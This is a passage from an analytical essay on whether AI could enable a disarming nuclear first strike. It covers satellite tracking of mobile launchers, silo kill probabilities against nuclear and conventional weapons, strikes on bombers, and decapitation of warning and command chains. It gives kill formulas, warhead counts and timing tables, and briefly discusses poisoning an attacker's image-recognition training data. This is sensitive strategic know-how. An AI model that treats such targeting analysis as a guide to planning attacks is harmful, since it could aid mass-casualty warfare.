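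To do better, the attacker would have to send new target positions to missiles in flight. Fetter and Sankaran report that the United States has avoided this for its nuclear missiles because an enemy might interfere with the signal or divert a warhead. Current American warheads also cannot manoeuvre once the missile releases them, about ten minutes after launch, so the attacker would need new missiles.

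Li assumed that China would have about 20 mobile ICBMs. He concluded that the United States could destroy them all, even if they were moving, as long as it knew where they were when it fired. The missiles would therefore have to stay hidden to survive.

### Tracking a whole force

Spotting a launcher once is much easier than knowing where it is at the moment of attack. A disarming strike requires knowing this for every launcher at the same time.

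*Hide and Seek* (2021), MacDonald's doctoral thesis at MIT, models the use of radar satellites to track mobile missile launchers. He simulated different constellations, estimated how uncertain the attacker would be about each launcher's position, and calculated how many warheads it would take to cover the area where the launcher might be. He found that tracking would require at least 50 satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars, and that the defender could defeat the system with countermeasures that were cheap or already available. He concluded that radar satellites were unlikely to make mobile missiles much more vulnerable.

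In a later paper, *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald (2023) argues that other researchers have implicitly assumed that crews operate their launchers badly. He finds that mobile missiles can easily survive today's sensors if crews take simple precautions, and he expects technical countermeasures to protect them into the near future as well.

A research proposal in the Stanton Foundation's *Stanton 2021 Nuclear Security Grant Program* (2021) explains how one such precaution works. The attacker has a probability map of a launcher's position, which shrinks to a point when a sensor detects the launcher and spreads out again when the launcher can move unobserved. Satellites follow predictable orbits, so crews can time their moves for gaps in coverage and hide the rest of the time. In a single 30-minute gap, a launcher can reach anywhere in the 1,260 square km of the earlier example.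 A second 30-minute gap doubles the distance and increases the area to about 5,030 square km. The attacker can search that area and rule out the places it can see into, but it cannot see into woods or tunnels.

The attacker can also find lost launchers again, so its chance of knowing every position at once depends on how quickly it does so. Suppose it loses each of China's 132 launchers once every ten days on average and takes a day to find it again. At any moment it would know where about 91% of them were, and about 12 would be missing. If the losses are independent, the chance of knowing all 132 positions at once is about one in 300,000. To have an even chance, the attacker would have to find each lost launcher within about an hour and a quarter.

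### How AI could help the attacker

Satellites produce far more images than human analysts can examine promptly. AI could check every image as it arrived, which would help the attacker find lost launchers in minutes rather than days. Fetter and Sankaran describe American military research on software that searches satellite images and other data for signs that North Korea or another adversary is preparing to launch missiles.

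Bracken expects the largest gain to come from combining sensors. He lists drone video, phone tracking, security cameras, hacked computers and reports from insiders, none of which would be enough alone. AI would decide where to point each sensor, combine the results and pass targets to the weapons. A launcher that is invisible from space may still pass a hacked traffic camera, or its driver may be carrying a phone. An article in The Cipher Brief describes the combination of radar, optical imagery and AI as already capable of constant, almost real-time global surveillance. That is hard to reconcile with the gaps that MacDonald and others found, unless "almost real-time" allows for delays of many minutes.

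Besides sorting images, superhuman AI could keep a probability map of each launcher's location, informed by the crew's habits, and direct the next satellite to look wherever that would most reduce the uncertainty. Long and Green, whose history of submarine tracking also covers mobile missiles, think most specialists exaggerate how hard the intelligence problem is. But the 1991 Scud hunt is a reason for caution, because the US-led coalition could not confirm that it had destroyed even one launcher from the air.

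Identification has to be extremely accurate because there are so many other vehicles. Fetter and Sankaran note that software that mistook only one in 10,000 other vehicles for a launcher could still produce about 100 false targets for each real one, which implies about a million other vehicles per launcher. As with submarines, repeated looks help less if they repeat the same errors, and a truck that resembles a launcher in one image may well resemble one in the next.

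Fetter and Sankaran also describe an experimental US Air Force program trained to recognise a missile from an oblique angle. When tested on a nearly vertical view of several missiles, it was right about 25% of the time but estimated its accuracy at 90%. That test is five years old, and today's AI is far better. (They also cite a 2020 warning that the cost of computing would make continued progress in AI unsustainable, which has not come true.) But their concern about misplaced confidence still applies, because an attacker would have to rely on the software's own estimate of its accuracy.

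### How the crews could respond

Covering a launcher is the cheapest way to protect it. According to Li, Chinese crews already use nets that distort a launcher's heat signature. They could also put a flat-sided box over the launcher, its sides tilted slightly so that radar waves bounce away from the satellite. Li calculates how many satellites it would then take to keep the same coverage.

| Launcher's apparent size on radar | Satellites needed |
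|---|---|
| 10 m² (no special cover) | 21 |
| 2 m² | 50 |
| 0.2 m² | 200 |
| 0.01 m² (theoretical limit) | 2,139 |

Tunnels block every kind of satellite sensor. An attacker who sees a launcher enter a tunnel can strike the entrances, but has to know about all of them.

Disguise may be harder to defeat than concealment. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on an ICBM that would travel in a vehicle that looked just like an ordinary articulated truck and weighed about as much as a loaded one. Fetter and Sankaran think that even the sharpest satellite images could not have distinguished it from hundreds of thousands of similar trucks. An attacker with good enough coverage might follow the truck from its base, so the disguise would work best if the truck could join ordinary traffic unobserved. Decoys instead make harmless objects look like launchers. Fetter and Sankaran suggest that a defender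 could cheaply deploy hundreds of false radio transmitters for each real one, with AI generating convincing messages.

The defender can also attack the attacker's image-recognition software. Tiny changes to an image, invisible to a person, can make a program misidentify an object, and a change designed to fool one program often fools others. The defender could therefore build its own program, find a paint pattern that fools it, and hope that the pattern also fools the attacker's. It could also poison the attacker's training data, for example by letting satellites photograph launchers with a distinctive feature for years and then removing the feature in a crisis. In 2020 researchers defeated 13 proposed defences against such manipulation, but Fetter and Sankaran conclude that neither side can be sure of success.

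An AI lead would probably help the attacker find mobile launchers. Its AI could look for weaknesses in its own detection software, compare radar with optical images and treat a suspiciously obvious launcher as a decoy. But launcher crews may not use their best tricks in peacetime, so the attacker might be unable to test its software against them. Unlike the air forces in Kosovo and Iraq, it would not have weeks to learn from its mistakes.

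Finally, the defender can jam or destroy the satellites. In *The U.S.-China Military Balance in Space* (2025), Burdette argues that any one satellite is hard to protect, but a network of hundreds or thousands can lose many and still be useful. He is writing about a war over Taiwan, in which American forces could still make good use of a damaged network. Tracking nuclear launchers requires more continuous coverage, because jamming that opens a half-hour gap in the right place may be enough to lose several of them. The Stanton Foundation proposal calls radar a potential single point of failure, since no other satellite sensor can monitor large areas at night and through cloud. But attacking the satellites would escalate a crisis, and the side tracking the launchers might respond by striking at once, while its last sightings were still recent.

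### What new satellites have changed by 2026

Satellites have become much cheaper and more numerous since Li wrote. Fetter and Sankaran report that launches rose from about 100 satellites a year in 2000–2010 to more than 2,800 in 2023. The company Planet had 21 small optical satellites that could photograph a given target six times a day, and it planned to raise this to as many as 30 times a day. Even if all 30 photographs were taken during 12 hours of daylight, they would be 24 minutes apart on average, long enough for a launcher to drive 16 km.

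The Finnish company ICEYE had 18 small radar satellites when Fetter and Sankaran wrote, and it has launched dozens more since. Each costs $5 million to $10 million, compared with about $1 billion for each additional large satellite in the 2007 study. But each covers only about a hundredth of the area, so matching one large satellite would take about 100 small ones, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. The cost of covering a given area has therefore fallen by half at most. The main gain is that many small satellites can revisit a place more often, and losing one matters less.

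Governments are building large constellations too. Since 2024 the US National Reconnaissance Office has launched more than a hundred small reconnaissance satellites, whose exact abilities are secret. China launched more than 400 satellites in about two years, partly for military surveillance and targeting. The worry now applies to American mobile launchers as well. *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific* (Wermeling, 2026) considers whether they could survive against Chinese forces.

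Fetter and Sankaran accept that hundreds or thousands of small radar satellites could provide persistent coverage. The United States could probably afford them even at MacDonald's estimate of a few hundred billion dollars, and an AI lead would make them easier to afford. If costs fell tenfold, as Pimpale predicts, the price would be a few tens of billions. Li thought 200 satellites too expensive in 2007, but that number looks modest now.

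Adding satellites weakens some countermeasures more than others. Crews who move only during gaps in coverage will have fewer and shorter gaps. A row of buildings hides a launcher from one side only, so it offers less protection when several satellites are overhead at different angles. Dense forest, tunnels, disguise and decoys lose much less of their value, because more satellites of the same kind would have the same limitations.

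### How much survival is enough

*Living with Uncertainty* (Wu, 2020) models a Soviet nuclear attack on China in 1984 and American attacks in 2000 and 2010, and finds that China's ability to retaliate was far from assured. China's leaders still kept this posture for decades, which Wu takes as a sign that they thought a low chance of retaliation was enough to deter. Wu's earlier *Certainty of Uncertainty* (2013) calls this principle "first strike uncertainty", meaning that China only had to prevent an enemy from being confident of complete success.

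Li's advice to China fits this principle. He recommends occasionally moving a few launchers in peacetime, in cloudy weather and without their warheads, and hiding them at new sites. China would need to show only that it could hide some launchers, so it would not have to keep its whole force on the road.

If Wu is right, AI that raised an attacker's chance of success from poor to good might change little, because China has already lived with a serious risk of being disarmed. The attacker would need to be almost certain of success, and it couldn't be if it failed to find even a few launchers. But the fact that neither superpower attacked in those years is weak evidence that uncertainty deterred them, because perhaps neither had a strong enough reason to attack. China's leaders also seem less content with uncertainty than they once were, given how much they have enlarged their arsenal.

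## Destroying missile silos and bomber bases, with and without nuclear weapons

Silos and bomber bases appear on commercial satellite images, so an attacker doesn't have to search for them. It is harder to break through the protection around each missile at hundreds of sites before the crews can fire. For most of the nuclear age this would have taken nuclear weapons, but several recent studies argue that conventional cruise missiles can now destroy silos too.

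### How a silo protects its missile

A silo has concrete and steel walls and an armoured door level with the ground. Its hardness is the peak overpressure it can withstand, measured in pounds per square inch (psi). Overpressure is the sudden rise in air pressure as a blast passes over. Snyder (2024), in *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos*, estimates that American silos can withstand 2,000 psi and Russian ones 900 to 1,500. He assumes that China's are no harder than Russia's, and calls the estimates highly uncertain. Parked bombers cannot survive more than a few psi. By the standard formula, a 100-kiloton explosion on the ground produces 5 psi almost 2 km away, but 1,500 psi only within about 190 m.

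A nuclear weapon can destroy a missile without crushing its silo. The blast hits the ground, which jerks the silo, and the wall strikes the missile inside. Designers hang the missile in shock absorbers and leave a gap around it, but better absorbers take up some of that gap. American engineers spent years trying to harden their existing silos beyond 2,000 psi, without success.

### The kill formula

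The chance of destroying a silo depends on two distances. The lethal radius is how far from the silo a weapon can explode and still destroy the missile. The circular error probable measures accuracy, and is the radius around the aim point within which half of a weapon's shots fall. The standard formula combines them:

probability of a kill = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius / circular error probable)²)

If the two distances are equal, half the shots land close enough and the probability is 50%. The inputs in this table are illustrative.

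| Weapon | Lethal radius | Circular error probable | One shot | Two independent shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 200 m | 100 m | 94% | 99.6% |
| Conventional | 3 m | 5 m | 22% | 39% |
| Conventional | 3 m | 2 m | 79% | 96% |

The nuclear figures are roughly those of a 100-kiloton warhead on an accurate missile. The conventional weapon has to hit the silo door, which is about 6 m across.

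Accuracy matters much more than explosive power. The lethal radius of a nuclear weapon grows only with the cube root of its explosive power, so halving the distance by which it misses helps as much as making the explosion eight times as powerful.

### Lieber and Press on accuracy

Lieber and Press built their case on this relationship. In *The End of MAD?* (2006), they concluded that the United States could conceivably destroy the long-range nuclear forces of Russia or China in a first strike. Pimpale thinks the article makes several optimistic assumptions. Their 2017 article examined the longer trend. According to their summary for the Belfer Center, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90% chance today. Missile guidance improved, and submarines became better at fixing their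 own position before launch.

They argue that plausible strikes could now eliminate even 200 silos. In 1985, an attack with two warheads per silo would have left about 166 of the 200 intact. If each warhead has a 90% chance of destroying its silo, an attack with two per silo leaves two silos intact on average, and there is about a 13% chance that none survives. A third warhead per silo raises that chance to 82%.

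Planners used to worry about sending several warheads to one silo because the first explosion could destroy or deflect the next warhead, a problem called fratricide. Lieber and Press think greater accuracy has removed this problem, according to Ludvik (2017) in *Article Review 88*. They argue that warheads now hardly ever miss, so one that fails to destroy its silo probably failed in flight and caused no explosion to disturb the next.

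Accuracy also allows smaller weapons. Most fallout comes from explosions low enough for the fireball to touch the ground and suck up soil. Lieber and Press argue that an accurate low-yield weapon can explode above that height and still destroy a hardened target, killing far fewer civilians. Pimpale suggests that with better guidance, a disarming strike could kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. He notes that the lower death toll would make an attack easier for leaders to contemplate, but no more likely to succeed.

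By the standard formula, a 5-kiloton explosion on the ground has a lethal radius of about 70 m against a 1,500-psi silo. With an error of 30 m, it would have about a 98% chance of destroying the silo. But exploding the weapon higher up weakens the blast at the silo. Smaller explosions also produce shorter blasts, which do less damage at the same peak pressure. Snyder corrects for this and gives a 90-kiloton Trident warhead an 89% chance against a Russian silo, compared with about 94% without the correction. The correction would be larger for a 5-kiloton weapon, so it is probably less reliable than the standard formula implies.

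Ludvik finds the argument about silos persuasive but thinks Lieber and Press may exaggerate the danger to other forces. They had to rely on Cold War data for submarines, and their analysis of mobile launchers covered North Korea, which is far smaller than Russia or China. He also points out that great powers have considered disarming strikes on small nuclear powers several times and have never carried one out. In *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons*, Lieber and Press say their main point is not about the balance between the United States and Russia. The technology behind the gain in accuracy is widely available, so Russia, China and Pakistan could acquire it too.

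### China's silo fields

China's 320 new silos are in three fields, with about 120 near Hami, 110 near Yumen and 90 in Inner Mongolia. Researchers, including a team at the Federation of American Scientists, discovered the fields in 2021. The silos are about 3 km apart, so an attacker needs at least one warhead for each. China is also expanding its older force of silos for the larger DF-5 missile to about 50.

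The next table uses the illustrative nuclear warhead, with a 94% chance per shot.

| Warheads per silo | Total for 320 silos | Average number surviving | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | 20 | practically zero |
| 2 | 640 | 1.3 | 29% |
| 3 | 960 | 0.1 | 92% |

If one missile in ten failed in flight, the attacker would need three warheads per silo to get the result the table shows for two. Even 640 warheads are more than a third of America's roughly 1,770 deployed warheads. An attack on China's mobile launchers could take another 1,060, even with fast and accurate tracking.

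Many of these warheads might hit empty silos. *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026) reports that American intelligence thinks only about a third are loaded. Kristensen and colleagues can reproduce the Pentagon's count of Chinese warheads only by assigning up to 160 warheads to these silo fields. If AI could identify the loaded silos from years of satellite images, the attacker might need only a third as many warheads. But the AI would have to be right about every silo it ruled out, and China could move missiles at night or put dummies in the empty silos.

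### Destroying a silo with ordinary explosives

Snyder's study is the first to work out how close a conventional weapon has to explode to destroy a missile in its silo. An explosion in the air is too brief to shake the silo enough. But some cruise missiles can bury themselves before they explode, and a buried explosion at close range shakes the ground as violently as a distant nuclear blast. Nobody has published details of the silos' shock absorbers, so Snyder compares the ground motion from a buried conventional warhead with that from a nuclear blast just strong enough to destroy the missile.

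He applies this to two American cruise missiles, the ship- and submarine-launched Tomahawk and the smaller, air-launched JASSM. Against a 1,500-psi silo, he finds a lethal radius of about 8.9 m for the Tomahawk and 5.6 m for the JASSM, measured from the centre of the silo. The US government says its precision weapons have a circular error probable of less than 3 m. The probabilities for errors of 2 m and 3 m in the two lower rows are Snyder's, and the others come from the kill formula.

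| Weapon | 2 m error | 3 m error | 5 m error | 10 m error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any weapon that must hit the door | 79% | 50% | 22% | 6% |
| JASSM exploding underground | 99.7% | 92% | about 60% | about 20% |
| Tomahawk exploding underground | almost 100% | 99.8% | 89% | 42% |

Snyder calculates that a Tomahawk that reaches its target would be at least as effective against a silo as many types of nuclear warhead, but nobody has published a test against a real silo. With less favourable assumptions and a 4 m error, his estimates fall to 80% for the Tomahawk and 59% for the JASSM. A layer of soil, a cage or extra shielding might slow the missile before it penetrates. Snyder is also unsure how accurate these missiles are when the enemy jams satellite navigation, or how many would get past air defences.

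### Penetrating bombs and the attack on Fordow

The United States first used its heaviest penetrating bomb, the 30,000-pound GBU-57, in June 2025. Seven B-2 stealth bombers dropped 14 of them on Iran, including 12 on the uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. Crews aimed six bombs down each of two ventilation shafts there. More than 125 aircraft took part, according to the White House's *Iran's Nuclear Facilities Have Been Obliterated* (2025).

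Accounts of the damage soon conflicted. The White House release quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth saying that the bombing had obliterated Iran's ability to create nuclear weapons. The Defense Intelligence Agency reportedly estimated in a leaked early assessment that it had delayed Iran's programme by only a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran again in 2026. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reports that key sites were badly damaged but that Iran might still have enough highly enriched uranium for up to 10 bombs after further processing. By September the Pentagon was hurrying to test weapons that may penetrate deeper than the GBU-57, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran’s Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump’s military options* (2026).

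A silo is a much easier target than Fordow, because the missile is just below a door at ground level. The main limit on bombing silos is the number of aircraft. The US Air Force has 19 B-2s, each able to carry two GBU-57s or 16 guided bombs of 2,000 pounds. If every aircraft flew and every smaller bomb destroyed a silo, one wave would destroy 304 silos, fewer than China's new fields contain. The bombers would also have to fly over China to drop their bombs. Fordow is more relevant to attacks on tunnels and command bunkers. Analysts also struggled to judge the damage there, as they had in Iraq and Kosovo, and disagreed about the results for weeks despite having studied the plant for years.

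### Hypersonic missiles and drones

Hypersonic missiles fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre in flight. The United States first wanted them to hit targets anywhere in the world in under an hour, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Conventional Prompt Global Strike and Long-Range Ballistic Missiles* (2021). Sanchez's *The Counter-Silo Capabilities of Conventional Prompt Strike Weapons* (2025) finds that they would be about as effective against silos as nuclear missiles if they met the accuracy goals set for American designs. The same would be true of accurate conventional warheads on ballistic missiles. His doctoral thesis, *Conventional Precision-Guided Hypersonic Weapons*, adds that hypersonic missiles might do as well with the accuracy already reported, but only if used in a way that would make them easy for missile defences to stop.

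Supporters of these weapons wanted them for smaller tasks. The Carnegie Endowment (2014) lists destroying anti-satellite weapons, killing terrorists and stopping a new nuclear state from using its arsenal. James Acton, a physicist who studied the weapons at Carnegie, warned that a country that detected a launch might think the missile was nuclear or misjudge where it was going. A salvo large enough to attack hundreds of silos would make both mistakes more likely.

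Hypersonic missiles are also expensive. The US Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2023 that an intermediate-range one would cost about $41 million. At that price, sending two to each of China's 320 new silos would cost about $26 billion. The United States could afford this over several years, but it has so far bought only small numbers of these missiles.

Drones are far cheaper. The American LUCAS, a copy of an Iranian design, costs $35,000 and flies about 500 miles, according to CSIS's *Last Rounds?*, but its warhead weighs only 40 pounds. One could wreck a bomber or a radar, but hundreds would probably do little to an armoured silo door.

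### The case for a conventional disarming strike

In *Masters of the Air*, Plesch and Galileo (2024) describe the evidence that the United States and its allies could destroy Russia's and China's nuclear forces without using nuclear weapons as "compelling – if not conclusive". They point to large stocks of cruise missiles and to Rapid Dragon, a system for launching pallets of JASSM cruise missiles from ordinary cargo aircraft. Four European countries have ordered a total of 1,216 long-range JASSMs, nearly ten for each of Russia's 126 occupied silos, but Washington would need those governments' consent to use them.

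Distance is a more serious problem. Snyder gives the Tomahawk a range of 1,600 km and the long-range JASSM 1,000 km. Russia's silos at Kozelsk are 812 km from Riga, within reach of the JASSM, but those at Tatishchevo are 1,800 km from the nearest international waters, too far for a Tomahawk fired from a ship there. The furthest bases that Plesch and Galileo list are 2,200 to 2,400 km from the edge of Russian airspace, so neither missile could reach them from outside it. A JASSM with an even longer range is in development, but CSIS says that none had been delivered by spring 2026.

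In a later article, *What the West Misses About China's Nuclear Build-up*, Plesch and Galileo emphasise that most of China's strategic nuclear forces are within 1,200 km of its coast. But the two largest silo fields are farther inland, with Yumen roughly 1,800 km from the nearest coast and Hami about 2,100 km. These missiles therefore cannot reach some 230 of the 320 new silos unless the attacker launches them from inside China or a neighbouring country.

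If range were no obstacle, the United States would probably have enough missiles. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 70% of Tomahawks work, get past the defences and destroy their target silos.

| Tomahawks per silo | Total for 320 silos | Average number surviving | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 640 | 29 | practically zero |
| 4 | 1,280 | 2.6 | 7% |
| 6 | 1,920 | 0.2 | 79% |

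Small Wars Journal's *Part 2* (2026) puts the American stock before the 2026 war with Iran at more than 3,100 Tomahawks, and the United States used over 1,000 of them in 39 days. That left about 2,100, barely enough to fire six at each silo, which would take 1,920. Two-thirds of the JASSMs were also left, according to CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions*. Getting the missiles into position would be harder. A destroyer or cruiser typically carries 10 to 61 Tomahawks and the largest missile-carrying submarines carry 154 each, so 1,920 would fill more than 12 of those submarines, but the navy has only four.

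Missiles can take years to replace. CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* projects that the stock of Tomahawks will not recover until late 2030, partly because recent production has been below 200 a year. The manufacturer aims to raise production above 1,000 a year. Stocks of JASSMs should recover within about a year.

### Time to fire back

Slow missiles give the defender time to launch its own. Plesch and Galileo calculate that a cruise missile would take 53 minutes to reach Kozelsk and two hours to reach Tatishchevo. (They also list a 12-minute flight to Kozelsk by the SM-2, a naval air-defence missile with a much shorter range.) Pimpale estimates that a nuclear missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive in under 10 minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a response. Russia can already launch on warning, and according to Asia Times,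 China's silo fields are part of a plan to do the same.

Plesch and Galileo reply that Russian and Chinese radars are poor at detecting stealthy, low-flying missiles, and that an attacker could overwhelm them with drones. They also cite a Pentagon advisory panel that saw no compelling need for weapons that arrive within an hour. But timing matters against silos, because the first explosion would alert the remaining crews, who could react before later missiles arrived. All the missiles would therefore have to arrive within a few minutes of each other, so those with the furthest to go would be in the air for two hours before anything exploded.

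Every additional missile also makes surprise less likely. Suppose an attacker launches 1,280, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of alerting the defender in time to respond. The chance that none of them does is about 28%. Snyder thinks an attack would more likely come during an escalating conventional war, when the defender would be watching more closely. The attack might be harder to recognise among the other missiles in the air, but the silo crews would be ready to fire.

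The attacker might hope that a non-nuclear strike would not bring a nuclear reply. Plesch and Galileo ask whether Russia or China would risk using nuclear weapons first after losing much of their nuclear force. Their leaders might not if only a handful of missiles were left, but if a hundred were still in their silos and more of the attacker's cruise missiles were on the way, they would have a strong reason to fire before losing the rest.

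### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine avoided the problem of long flight times by launching drones close to their targets. Its security service had spent about 18 months smuggling small quadcopters into Russia and hiding them under the roofs of wooden cabins on trucks. Drivers, apparently unaware of the cargo, parked near the bases. The roofs opened by remote control, and 117 drones took off. One of the bases, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. Operators steered the drones over Russian mobile phone networks, and Ukraine said AI could take over if the signal failed.

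Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials told Reuters that about 20 were hit and around 10 of those destroyed, and satellite images showed roughly a dozen bombers destroyed or badly damaged. Some of these were medium-range Tu-22M3s, which are not included in the usual count of about 60 Russian long-range bombers. The losses were still serious because Russia no longer makes the Tu-95, the older of its two long-range bombers.

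Ukraine's drone attack would have failed as a disarming strike, since most of the bombers survived. One truck caught fire before its drones could attack, and bomber losses were confirmed at only two of the five targeted bases. But Ukraine was trying to weaken the force that was bombing its cities, and it did so with drones that cost perhaps a few thousand dollars each. A richer attacker with thousands of drones near every base could do far more damage, if it could keep such a large operation secret.

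Russia answered with a heavy missile and drone attack on Ukrainian cities and moved many bombers to more distant bases. It did not use nuclear weapons, although its doctrine could be read as permitting this after an attack on its nuclear forces. This is some evidence that a limited non-nuclear attack can happen without leading to nuclear war. But Russia had lost only a small part of the least important arm of its nuclear force, and its silos, submarines and mobile launchers were untouched. If its silos were attacked, its leaders would have much more to lose and would have to decide how to respond much faster.

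### Where AI would help

Guidance is the most promising use of AI against silos. A missile that loses satellite navigation can navigate by comparing camera images with stored images of the ground. If better image recognition reduced the error from 10 m to 3 m, a JASSM's chance of destroying a Russian silo would rise from about 20% to 92%. Further gains in accuracy would add little, because the missile would already be hitting almost exactly where it was aimed.

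AI could also route thousands of missiles to avoid radars and arrive together, and redirect missiles in flight to new targets when others failed. Human planners would struggle to do this for a single attack on several hundred silos, while AI could redo the plan every time a radar moved.

Making Tomahawks cheaper would not help much, because the United States can already afford them. At $2.6 million each, 1,920 Tomahawks cost about $5 billion, so even if AI cut the price tenfold, the saving would be small relative to the US defence budget. CSIS describes the shortage as one of time rather than money, since a new order takes about three years to start arriving. AI would matter more if it helped factories expand quickly, or if it made hypersonic missiles nearly as cheap as cruise missiles are now.

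AI cannot increase the energy in a given weight of explosive. A 90-kiloton nuclear warhead releases about as much energy as 200,000 Tomahawk missiles, so it can miss by 100 m and still have a good chance of destroying its target. A conventional weapon has to make up for its smaller yield with accuracy, so anything that stops it a few metres short can defeat it.

Better software cannot make a cruise missile cover 2,000 km in much less than two hours. A hypersonic missile flying at eight times the speed of sound would take about 14 minutes, roughly as long as a nuclear missile launched from a submarine. An attacker without enough hypersonic missiles would have to hide its weapons near the silos beforehand, as Ukraine did near Russian airfields, or stop the rival's leaders from learning of the attack and ordering a launch.

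## Cutting off warning and command before a rival can launch

An attack on silos achieves little if the missiles have launched before it arrives. To launch in time, the defender has to detect the attack, judge that it is real, decide what to do and get an order to the crews. An attacker could try to prevent this by blinding the sensors, or by killing or isolating the people who can give the order.

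### From detection to launch

The American warning and command chain is the best documented. Infrared satellites detect a missile's hot exhaust soon after launch, and ground radars detect the missile itself once it rises above their horizon. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress requested, explains that two kinds of sensor using different physical principles must confirm an attack. Officers then hold a conference to assess the threat and bring in the president if it looks serious.

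Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. He chooses from plans in a briefcase that a military aide carries, and proves his identity with codes on a card. The Pentagon's command centre then sends a short encrypted message to the launch crews. Brown and Lewis's *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate* puts the launch process at two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for those on submarines.

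An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, but steps other than the president's decision use up most of that time. Lewis estimates in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* that the president would have two or three minutes at best to weigh the options. The journalist Annie Jacobsen puts it at about six minutes, according to Inkstick's *No Time for Nuclear War*.

### How many minutes a defender has

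| Attacking weapon | Approximate time to impact |
|---|---|
| Land-based missile from another continent | 30 minutes after launch |
| Submarine missile fired from close by on a low path | under 10 minutes after launch |
| Weapon already in orbit | 8 minutes after it starts to descend |

A low path shortens a missile's flight and keeps it below the radar horizon for longer, at some cost in range and accuracy.

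A weapon in orbit has to slow down before it can fall. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union deployed an orbital weapon that would have fired a braking rocket for one minute, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The FOBS of War*. As a rough calculation, a weapon 200 km up that lost a tenth of its speed would reach the ground about eight minutes later and 3,300 km further along its path. The Outer Space Treaty bans keeping nuclear weapons in orbit, so the Soviet Union would have launched its weapon only when needed and brought it down before it completed an orbit. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Weapons In Space* describes a similar Chinese test in August 2021. Such a weapon can approach the United States from the south, avoiding radars that face north, but infrared satellites could still detect its launch.

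A weapon already in orbit would give no such warning. But it would pass near any particular target only a few times a day, so an attacker would need a large number of these weapons to hit many command posts at once.

Russia would probably have less warning of an attack than the United States. In *A Route to Armageddon*, the MIT physicist Theodore Postol (2022) estimates that Russian leaders would have seven or eight minutes' warning of a missile launched from an American submarine. He thinks Russian satellites can detect a missile only against the dark background of space, not against the Earth, which would leave Russia dependent on radar. Three Russian experts he quotes reply that a new satellite system was due for completion by 2020 and that Russia can detect an attack in time.

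| Step in a Russian launch, as estimated by Postol | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Attacking missiles rise into radar view | 1 |
| Radars track them and estimate the size of the attack | 1 |
| Leaders confer and decide | 1 to 3 |
| Command posts send the order and crews authenticate it | 2 to 4 |
| Crews carry out the launch | 1 to 3 |
| Missiles get clear of their silos | 1 |
| Total | 7 to 13 |

With eight minutes' warning, only the quickest version of this sequence would work. Even if every other step went as fast as possible, leaders would have only two minutes to decide.

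### Who can launch on warning

In 1979, the United States adopted the option of launching its missiles on warning of an attack, according to the online magazine War on the Rocks. Hays notes that Washington deliberately leaves unclear whether it would launch on warning, wait for the first explosions or ride out the whole attack. Chambers and colleagues say that successive administrations have chosen not to rely on launching early because American submarines at sea would survive. Russia can also launch on warning if its sensors give it enough time. Britain and France have no silo-based missiles to launch before an attack lands.

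China is still building the ability to launch on warning. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) says Chinese infrared satellites can reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Large radars can then confirm the alert. In December 2024 Chinese crews launched several ICBMs in quick succession, as they would have to in a real attack. *Launch on warning* (Gorgoń, 2026) argues that these sensors and the chain of command are better evidence of China's change of doctrine than its growing number of warheads.

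If an American submarine missile took 14 minutes to reach a Chinese silo, an alert after four minutes would leave China ten minutes to launch. Postol estimates that in Russia the steps from the leaders' decision onwards take between five and eleven minutes. At that pace, China might just launch in time. But in peacetime nearly all of China's missiles have no warheads fitted. The Pentagon also reports that corruption in procurement led to faulty lids on some silos.

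China's system may not cover a conventional attack. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, find that Chinese military writers want to detect cruise missiles and stealth aircraft to shoot them down, rather than to launch nuclear missiles before the attack arrives. An attacker with enough cruise missiles in range might therefore destroy silos while their crews waited for a ballistic missile warning.

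### Decapitation and the preparations against it

Decapitation means killing a state's leaders or cutting them off from their forces. It appeals to an attacker because a few successful strikes might prevent the use of thousands of warheads. According to a 2019 Carnegie Endowment analysis, if the president died before acting, getting a valid order from a successor would be very difficult.

Nuclear-armed states have prepared for attempts to cut off their warning and command since the early Cold War. They built deep bunkers for their leaders, but an attacker can learn where a bunker is and target its entrances and antennas. Aircraft are harder to target once airborne. The United States has four E-4B aircraft that can serve as flying headquarters and 16 E-6Bs that relay orders. It kept a command aircraft in the air continuously from 1961 to 1990, and now keeps crews on alert instead.

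American forces can receive orders by satellite and over several radio bands. An E-6B aircraft trails a long antenna to transmit at very low frequencies, which penetrate seawater, so a submarine can receive an order without surfacing. Satellites are more exposed. General John Hyten, a former head of US Strategic Command, called the large infrared warning satellites "big, fat, juicy targets", and the Pentagon is now adding many smaller ones.

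Leaders can also delegate authority in advance. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorised some senior commanders to use nuclear weapons in an emergency if they could not reach him. In Britain, each new prime minister writes letters of last resort to the captains of the country's four missile submarines, with orders to follow if an attack has destroyed the government and all contact is lost. Only the prime minister knows the orders, so an attacker cannot know whether killing the prime minister would prevent retaliation or set it off. Hays finds no public evidence that American submarines carry similar orders.

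### What is known about Perimeter

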